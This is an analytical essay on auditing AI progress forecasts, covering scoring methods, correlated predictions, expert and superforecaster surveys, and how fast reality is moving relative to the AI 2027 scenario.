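Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the full period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results don't depend on which technologies they included, but an auditor looking for a baseline for a new technology can't assume that its costs will fall.

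Their formula can still provide a rough range for Cotra's question. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From five hours at the start of 2026, that trend leads to about 16 hours at the end. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster vary more from year to year. Extending their fitted line to this rate of growth gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 doublings a year. With six years of data, the formula then gives 60% ranges of these sizes:

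| Years ahead | Range around the trend |
|---|---|
| 1 | Divide or multiply by 2.3 |
| 3 | Divide or multiply by 5.2 |
| 5 | Divide or multiply by 10.6 |

These figures are crude, because they apply results about costs to a measure of ability, and time horizons have grown faster than any technology in the sample improved. But they show that a five-year extrapolation can establish little, since even if the trend holds on average, the forecast has a 40% chance of being off by more than a factor of ten.

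For the end of 2026, the baseline's 60% range is about 7 to 38 hours. Cotra calculated that the faster trend since 2024 would have led to about 43 hours instead, so the table also includes a range of the same relative width around that figure:

| Forecast | 60% range | Score if the outcome is 27 hours | Score if it is 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 15 to 40 hours | 1.42 | 4.34 |
| Trend since 2019 | 7 to 38 hours | 2.43 | 5.71 |
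| Trend since 2024 | 18.5 to 100 hours | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Measured against the trend since 2019, Cotra's forecast has a skill of 42% if the outcome is 27 hours and 24% if it is 60 hours. Her forecast scores better than the trend since 2024 if the outcome is 27 hours, but worse if it is above about 46 hours. Cotra had both trends in mind when she made the forecast, so neither is an obviously unfair baseline, and the auditor should report both comparisons.

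### Errors in levels and errors in dates

An auditor can describe the same miss as a wrong level or a wrong date. On a steady exponential trend, multiplying the error in doublings by the doubling time converts the error in level to an error in time. If the longest horizon at the end of 2026 were 60 hours, Cotra's median would be 1.32 doublings too low. Progress would then be about 156 days ahead of her forecast if horizons doubled every 118 days, or 280 days ahead if they doubled every 212 days. When progress is fast, a large error in level can correspond to an error of only a few months in the date.

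Progress on a single test often comes in jumps, so a forecast's error in score and its error in timing can give opposite impressions. In December 2024, Cotra registered a forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week later, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. A forecast of 24% for the day Cotra registered hers would have been 22 points too high but only about a week too early. The auditor should report both errors and decide in advance which one matters for the audit's purpose.

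Date forecasts raise another problem when the event hasn't happened yet. If a forecaster's median date for human-level AI is 2032, an auditor in 2026 can't say how many years off it is. But if the forecaster gave a full distribution, the auditor can already check part of it, because it includes probabilities that the event would happen by dates that have passed. The CRPS is an average over cut-off dates, so the auditor can score those dates now and the rest later.

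Imagine two people who made forecasts in January 2023 about an event that still hadn't happened by the end of 2025:

| Probability that it happens by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 50% | 15% |
| 2025 | 70% | 30% |
| **Average Brier score so far** | **0.26** | **0.04** |

The late forecaster is well ahead, but someone who had said "never" would have a perfect score so far. If the event then happened in 2026, and the early and late forecasters had given it 85% and 45% by the end of that year, their averages over four dates would be 0.20 and 0.10. A partial score is still proper for the dates it covers, as long as the auditor chooses those dates without regard to the outcome, but it doesn't test the probabilities a forecaster gave for later years.

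If the forecaster gave only a median date, the auditor has one cut-off to score and can't score it until the event happens or that date passes.

### Many forecasts that depend on one trend

Most of these calculations become more reliable with more forecasts, but only if the forecasts can be wrong independently of each other. Cotra's list for 2026 includes a prediction that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will reach 169. The index combined 37 benchmarks at the time, and she wrote that her median for any of them that is far from saturation is whatever the index forecast implies. An auditor could score that as dozens of forecasts, but they would all depend on the same judgement about how fast AI is improving. If AI improved faster than she expected, most of them would be wrong in the same direction.

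A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the scores of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts give about as much information about average accuracy as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Adding more hardly helps, because with that correlation the total can never exceed two. Metaculus assumed that its 64 yes-or-no questions were independent when it simulated their scores. If the correlation was only 0.1, they were worth about nine independent questions, and luck could have moved the average much further than the simulation suggests. The AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, are open to the same doubt.

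Cotra's least likely predictions are also linked. She gave a 10% chance to AI almost fully automating AI research by the end of 2026, 5% to AI outperforming the best human expert in every field, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control. She thought the last two, if they happened, would mainly result from the first. If that automation doesn't happen, all three forecasts will look good, mostly for the same reason.

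Two forecasting methods may not provide two independent tests. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond's backtests included many overlapping forecasts. Forecasts made in 1990 and 1991 for the same technology use almost the same data and cover almost the same future, so their 6,391 forecasts from 53 technologies amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. They simulated the whole exercise many times, including the overlaps, to see how much the results would vary by chance. An auditor with a smaller collection can group the forecasts that depend on the same trend, average the scores within each group, and use the number of groups as the sample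 size when judging whether the results could be due to luck.

Past errors can help identify the groups. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark, which suggests that those questions belong together. But her forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies was much too low. She predicted about $17 billion, measured as December 2025 revenue multiplied by 12, and the outcome was $30.5 billion. Part of that gap may come from a starting figure that was too low. Still, the errors went in opposite directions, so revenue probably belongs in its own group. Grouped this way, her eleven questions for 2025 and her much longer list for 2026 each amount to only a handful of separate tests.

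## The record of expert surveys and forecasting panels

Cotra's forecasts are one person's work, and her lists are too short to separate skill from luck. In surveys and tournaments, dozens or thousands of people answer the same questions at about the same time, so an auditor can compare groups and check whether the people who know most about AI forecast it best.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

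In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The group included experts in these fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. They answered 172 questions while trying to persuade one another.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how the forecasts turned out. For four questions about AI, it gives the probability that each group had put on the result that occurred:

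| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

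Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four questions aren't independent, because they all depend mainly on how fast language models were improving. If they were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the four questions provide less evidence than two independent questions would.

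On the climate questions, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only about AI. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been optimistic about their own field, as the climate experts were, in a period when AI happened to advance quickly.

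Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

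Individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues", partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. "No change" is an excellent forecast for both, but it would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly. Anyone choosing a method for forecasting AI therefore needs the baseline results for the AI questions alone, rather than the pooled comparison.

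The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers had also hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. They divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the people most worried about AI nor those least worried had a clearly better forecasting record. Even a strong correlation would have been weak evidence about whose risk estimates to trust, since these questions covered about three years and the risk estimates cover nearly eighty.

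More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament collected its forecasts once, but in 2025 the same institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions every month. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), little earlier work had systematically mapped what experts and the public believe about AI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second survey. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes, so fewer than half came from computer science or industry.

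Most of the panel's forecasts are for the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040. AI systems have already overtaken some of them.

In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached the score predicted for 2030 soon after the survey closed.

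A reader commented that the hard section contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them (33%). The best four models before it had solved one each (7%), and three different problems between them. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval around 33% runs from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still wrong, because it was about the published score, but the jump from 7% to 33% is weaker evidence of a gain in programming ability than it appears.

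The figure is also in some doubt. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares his own forecasts and those of several groups with what happened. A dated copy of the leaderboard would show whether he and the institute used different problems, models or days. On either figure, the experts' median for 2026 was much too low.

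The miss on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was even larger. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94%, almost his figure for 2030, by September 2026.

The panel came closer on time horizons. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon any system would achieve by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was above the public's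 median and about 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median forecast seems to have gone wrong because it matched METR's original estimate of the trend since 2019, whatever the individual experts were thinking. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings. Over the eight and a half months from the opening of the survey to the end of the year, that is one doubling every seven months, the same rate as METR's original estimate. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every 131 days, METR's later estimate, it would end the year at about 5.8 hours, close to Todd's prediction of six.

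Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts this time. Asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as they had in mid-2025. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating the most, by 0.39 of a level, compared with 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Superforecasters were the more sceptical group in the tournament, but that may not hold for later forecasts.

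### What AI researchers expected

The panel's experts include many people who study AI's effects without building it. The organisation AI Impacts instead surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The most widely quoted result is the estimated year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents got a differently worded question, about when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

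| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The figures for the fourth, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, come from a Hungarian news report, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

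In the 2024 survey, the dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are 56 years apart, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain a similar gap in 2023. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs first may have made people more cautious, or that some respondents pictured companies adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only whether it would be possible.

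The forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a year and asked for a probability. For "every task" in the 2023 survey, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. They combined the two with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

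The headline year also depends on the statistical method. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. A five-year error in one of these surveys is weak evidence about the researchers' foresight, since a change of wording can move the answer by decades.

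The surveys also miss many of the people they were meant to include. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those with a working email address. Grace and colleagues looked up a sample of the people who hadn't replied and found that researchers in industry had been 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. In 2024 the response rate was 10%, and 1,580 people remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented that year as well, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. Those staff know about models before the public does, so the surveys may miss some of the best-informed people.

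Few of the forecasts can be graded yet. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. They couldn't, but a single 10% forecast of something that didn't happen is almost no evidence about the respondents' accuracy.

### The famous mathematics problem

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and one of those forecasts can now be compared with a striking outcome. According to Todd, the median answer in December 2024 was that AI wouldn't solve an unsolved mathematics problem "like a Millennium problem" until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

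On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The next day, the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On the face of it, the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late.

The exact wording complicates the comparison. AI Impacts repeats its questions from one survey to the next with few changes, and Grace and colleagues print the 2023 version in full. The AI system receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and must "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents forecast when this will become feasible, which the researchers defined as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose.

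Alpöge says he gave Claude more than a list of problems. In his account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't meet a strict reading of the condition about human input. The question is easier than "prove the Riemann hypothesis" in two other respects. Any problem on a long list would count, and it is enough that a leading lab could solve one within a year, even if nobody has yet.

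Todd made his comparison in October, before Alpöge's proof, using OpenAI's solution of another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. He adds that AI had by then solved hundreds of other important open problems. An auditor would have to find out how much human help went into each solution, and a single one without human help would settle the question. A company whose model can finish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis faster than the mathematician guiding it can probably get such a solution within a year, so the task most likely became feasible in 2026 or earlier. But the auditor should state in the row that this is a judgement about feasibility, and that the Riemann proof alone doesn't establish it.

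In August and September 2025, LEAP asked the looser question of whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. Alpöge's proof easily meets that condition, unless the panel's rules require a decision by the prize's organisers. The experts' forecasts were 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to a summary by Bazir. They disagreed widely about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The 20% forecast for 2030 is a serious miss, but a much smaller one than "28 years too late".

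The 28 years may also exaggerate the researchers' error because a median date doesn't show how much probability they put on the first two years. In the 2023 survey, the curve for "every task" reached 10% after four years and 50% after 24. If the curve for the mathematics problem had a similar shape, the researchers gave a small but real chance to a solution by the end of 2026. An auditor needs to read that probability off the whole curve to score them properly.

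The researchers' answers are also inconsistent, because they put the date for machines that can do every task before the date for solving the mathematics problem. In 2023, their 50% dates were 2047 for every task and 2050 for the mathematics problem. A year later, the dates were 2042 and about 2054. Some inconsistency is to be expected, since different people answered the two questions and each task had only around 250 respondents. But a twelve-year gap still suggests that many respondents hadn't thought hard about either date, and perhaps hadn't connected the two. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

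### Todd's comparison and his own record

Todd's article brings many of these results together. He concludes that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic, though slightly. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

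He also checked himself. In March 2025, he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. That article included some figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. He now judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. These are the formal forecasts he made later, as a member of the panel:

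| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025, by his figure |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | Above 3 hours since the spring |
| Work tasks done with AI help, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high, he thinks |
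| AI solves a Millennium problem by December 2027 | 7% chance | Happened in 2026 |

Todd counts three forecasts inside the ranges he gave and two misses, both much too slow. This makes his record look slightly better than it was, because he leaves out his forecast about the Millennium problem, which he calls "woefully off". Of the three forecasts inside his ranges, only the one about work tasks had an outcome to check, for the end of 2025. The other two weren't due until the end of December 2026.

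His explanation of the causes is more useful than the count. Benchmark progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often forecast something halfway between, but it stayed fast. He had also misjudged how scores rise. On the kind of curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had expected it to be more like going from 10% to 12%. In mathematics, he had thought that AI might get good at hard problems with known answers long before it had new ideas. By the end of 2025 he had corrected the first two mistakes, and he says his forecasts improved.

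Hedging between two trends is reasonable when nobody knows which will continue. Because he hedged, most of the errors in his table have the same cause, the acceleration in 2024. That acceleration also accounts for most of the errors in the panel's horizon forecasts and in Cotra's.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

The evidence supports Todd's headline well for benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue, but less well for the rest of the economy. Most forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd, who expected the same, agrees that they were right. They don't deserve much credit, since a "no change" baseline would have been right too. On adoption, most of the panel expected people to do about 4% of work tasks with AI help by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. That is a much smaller underestimate than predicting 14% for a score that was at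 least 33% within weeks.

Forecasters therefore looked too cautious in 2026 if judged only by benchmark results, but about right if judged only by GDP and employment. The larger economic predictions are still unresolved. Portfolio reports that the panel's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey in which economists, technology workers and forecasters thought that the fastest AI progress could push American growth to rates last seen around the Second World War. Slow progress would leave that conditional forecast untested.

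Timing also favours Todd's conclusion, because forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that are too high. For example, of ten forecasts of the best score on some test at the end of 2030, five might be too low and five too high. The best score can't fall, so a low forecast is proved wrong as soon as an AI system passes it. By late 2026, AI systems may already have passed two or three of the low forecasts, but nobody will be able to show that any of the high ones is wrong for another four years. An auditor who collects "overtaken" forecasts in 2026 will find only underestimates, even though half of the ten forecasts were too high.

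Several of the most striking results come from forecasts that could have failed this early only by predicting progress that was too slow. These include the panel's 33% for 2030, the researchers' 2054 and the forecasts for the 2022 tournament's Olympiad question, which asked for the year in which AI would win gold. If no system had won gold by mid-2025, that question would still have been open and the organisers would have averaged three AI questions instead of four. Leaving it out raises the superforecasters' average from 9.7% to 12.2% and the experts' from 24.6% to 30.0%.

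These changes are small, so the bias explains only part of the pattern. The other three tournament questions were about benchmark scores, and both groups gave those outcomes low probabilities too. AI also passed three forecasts for the end of 2026 about a year early: Todd's for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and the panel's median for LiveCodeBench Pro. Those forecasts fall due within weeks, so any that were too high would by now be nearly as easy to spot as ones that were too low. Forecasters did underestimate how fast benchmark scores would rise up to 2026. It is not yet possible to know how many of them expected too much for 2030 and beyond.

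A claim about "almost everyone" also depends on whom the auditor asks. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025, for example, were mostly too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses the AI Digest's survey for that year. The survey was partly meant to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. Like the tournament's questions, its questions are not a random sample of things that might happen with AI, and people who hold that worldview may be more eager to answer them.

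A fairer test would use questions written before anyone knew the answers, all due on one date, and include quantities that can rise or fall. LEAP's questions for the end of 2026 come close. Besides the benchmark scores, panelists predicted the capacity of the world's largest data centres, the share of new hires at big technology companies who have a year's experience or less, and the stock-market or private valuation per employee of leading AI companies. Valuation per employee started at $14.2 million, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more.

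## Measuring how fast reality is moving against a scenario

Surveys such as LEAP collect separate figures for separate dates. A scenario joins many figures into one story, so an auditor can also measure how far the world has moved through it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made this possible by including dated numbers in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They called it their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. In the story, which starts in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that do more and more of its research. The agents take over its programming in early 2027 and lead to superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, by the end of that year.

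### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. To calculate it for one quantity, an auditor takes its value on the day of the check and finds the date on which the scenario had the same value. If t₀ is the start of the scenario, T the day of the check and s the matching date in the scenario, then

pace = (s − t₀) / (T − t₀)

If the world needs ten months to get where the scenario was after six, the pace is 0.6.

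Often the scenario gives only a starting value, y₀, and a predicted value, y₁, for the day of the check. The auditor then has to assume a path between them. On a straight line, the scenario reaches the actual value y at s = t₀ + (T − t₀)(y − y₀)/(y₁ − y₀). Putting that into the first formula leaves

pace = (y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

which is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain.

On SWE-bench Verified, the software test, the scenario started from a score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The pace is therefore (74.5 − 72)/(85 − 72) = 2.5/13, or 0.19. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives these three scores and calls the progress surprisingly slow. It links to a spreadsheet with an entry for every quantitative prediction, which readers can use to check the 0.19.

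The result depends heavily on the starting score. Scores on this test can differ by several points depending on whether a model gets one attempt or chooses the best of several. If the auditor had started from 65%, the pace would have been 9.5/20, or 0.48. Using a logit scale instead of a straight line, with the original starting score, changes the result less, to 0.16. The date of the check also matters. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, which the straight line reaches about 2.8 months into the scenario if "mid-2025" means August. Nine months had passed, so the pace was 0.31.

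*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, was much more favorable, reporting that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. If they took six months instead of five, reality moved at 0.83 times the scenario's pace. But according to the AI Futures Project's figures, no system had reached the predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified even by December, so at least one of the August predictions was clearly missed.

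### The authors' own gradings

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions against the position at the end of 2025. These are some of the comparisons:

| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
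| Training runs much larger than GPT-4.5's | At least one | Probably none |

Applying the first formula to the valuation requires no assumption about the path. The scenario's company took a little over two months to reach $500 billion and OpenAI took about six, so the actual pace was roughly 0.4 times the scenario's.

Progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged by category. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The authors thought most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents. One exception was their prediction that OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They judged the real lead among the top American companies to be zero to two months.

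When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also found a larger qualitative miss. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

### Four choices that move the answer

The difference between the two gradings may mean that AI sped up between February and August, but the authors' methods could also account for much of it.

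Seven of the 15 predictions in February were about compute, so they made up 47% of the average over individual predictions. Most of them were close to schedule. If they averaged 95%, for example, the other eight must have averaged 57.5% to give a mean of 75%. The authors prefer to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason if the aim is to date future abilities, and averaging by category lowers their score, so the choice isn't self-serving. Their case would be stronger if they had fixed the weights in April 2025.

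The August grading raises the same question about public opinion. The authors' biggest error was expecting a survey to show people paying much more attention to AI. That prediction belongs in a grade for the scenario as a whole, but it has little to do with how fast AI improves, so including it makes the pace a worse guide to when the rest of the scenario will happen.

**Removing older predictions.** In August the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and listed this among some minor changes of method. Suppose five equally weighted categories average 65%, and the one containing old benchmarks stands at 19%. Removing that category raises the average to 76.5%, although nothing in the world has changed. Dropping compute predictions that were on schedule would lower the average, so the net effect isn't obvious. There is a case for leaving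 out a test that no longer tracks progress, but the auditor should then publish separate averages for the original and new sets.

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work, here the software side of AI research. No leaderboard reports it, so it has to be estimated. After *AI 2027* was published, its authors lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, because a randomised trial by METR had found that experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they were allowed AI tools. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was then about equal to the scenario's starting value, which made progress look close to zero.

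Suppose, for example, that a scenario has uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.50 in a year, and the auditor now thinks it really rose from 1.05 to 1.25. The pace is 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, if measured from the scenario's start, and 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, if measured from the revised start. The lower figure shows how far behind schedule the world is, and the higher one shows how fast it is moving. The authors kept the harsher method, measuring from the scenario's start, and acknowledged that it made "pace" an unnatural description.

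The present value of uplift is just as uncertain. In August the authors cited a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The authors also cited an internal Anthropic survey from April, in which staff estimated their coding uplift at 4 on average. Kokotajlo's estimate was 2.

The chart of the 80% time horizon published alongside the scenario showed the wrong curve. At the end of 2025, horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model the chart was meant to show. An auditor who follows the rule of keeping a forecast's exact words should grade the curve that readers saw and report the corrected figure beside it. Otherwise, forecasters could repair a failed prediction by finding a mistake in it later. Both figures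 also rely on an adjustment for METR's newer set of tasks, and Naam's objection that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do at work applies to both.

### An independent tracker with six status levels

Somebody with no connection to the authors has followed 53 predictions from the scenario for about a year. The tracker has a page for each one, with the original claim, evidence on both sides and a note of what would change the verdict. AI agents collect the evidence every week, and a person approves each change of status. These were the results in a 2026 summary:

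| Status | Predictions | Share of the 44 that can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 | 32% |
| Ahead | 3 | 7% |
| On track | 10 | 23% |
| Behind | 4 | 9% |
| Emerging | 13 | 30% |
| Not yet testable | 9 | – |

The tracker's author adds up the first three rows and reports that 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the nine untestable predictions raises this to 61%, and also leaving out the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions lowers it to 26%.

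None of the tracker's six levels means "wrong". A prediction of 85% by mid-2025 failed once that date passed, but it can only be marked "behind", which suggests it might still succeed. The author also says that most of the capability predictions are running late, yet only four are marked "behind" in the table. Some of the other late ones may be among the 13 marked "emerging".

Unlike the pace multiplier, the tracker covers claims without numbers. Its author noticed that predictions about security risks were coming true earlier than those about benchmarks. In the scenario, an AI system with strong hacking abilities appears in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that a preview of its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. An average pace of 65% would hide the difference between the two kinds of prediction. The tracker is only partly independent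 of that average, though, because its author uses the AI Futures Project's grading as one reference point for setting statuses.

### Turning a pace into dates

The authors use the multiplier to move the rest of the story. They treat the start of the scenario as 2025.25 and the automation of coding as 2027.0, which is 1.75 years later. At a given pace, the new date is

2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

For the arrival of superintelligence at the end of 2027, the 1.75 becomes 2.75. Applying this to several of the published figures gives:

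| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice between averaging by category (65%) and taking the median prediction (84%) moves the date for automated coding by seven months and the date for superintelligence by almost a year.

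The formula assumes that, at every level of ability, real AI systems improve at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. But in the scenario, progress until 2027 comes mostly from people using more compute and better methods. After that it comes increasingly from AI systems doing the research, and each advance speeds up the next, so the pace measured in the first stage is of little use for predicting the pace in the second.

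Suppose the world moves at 65% of the scenario's pace until coding is automated in December 2027. If the second stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, then runs at the scenario's pace, superintelligence arrives in December 2028. If it runs at 40% of that pace, superintelligence arrives in June 2030. Both dates are consistent with the record so far.

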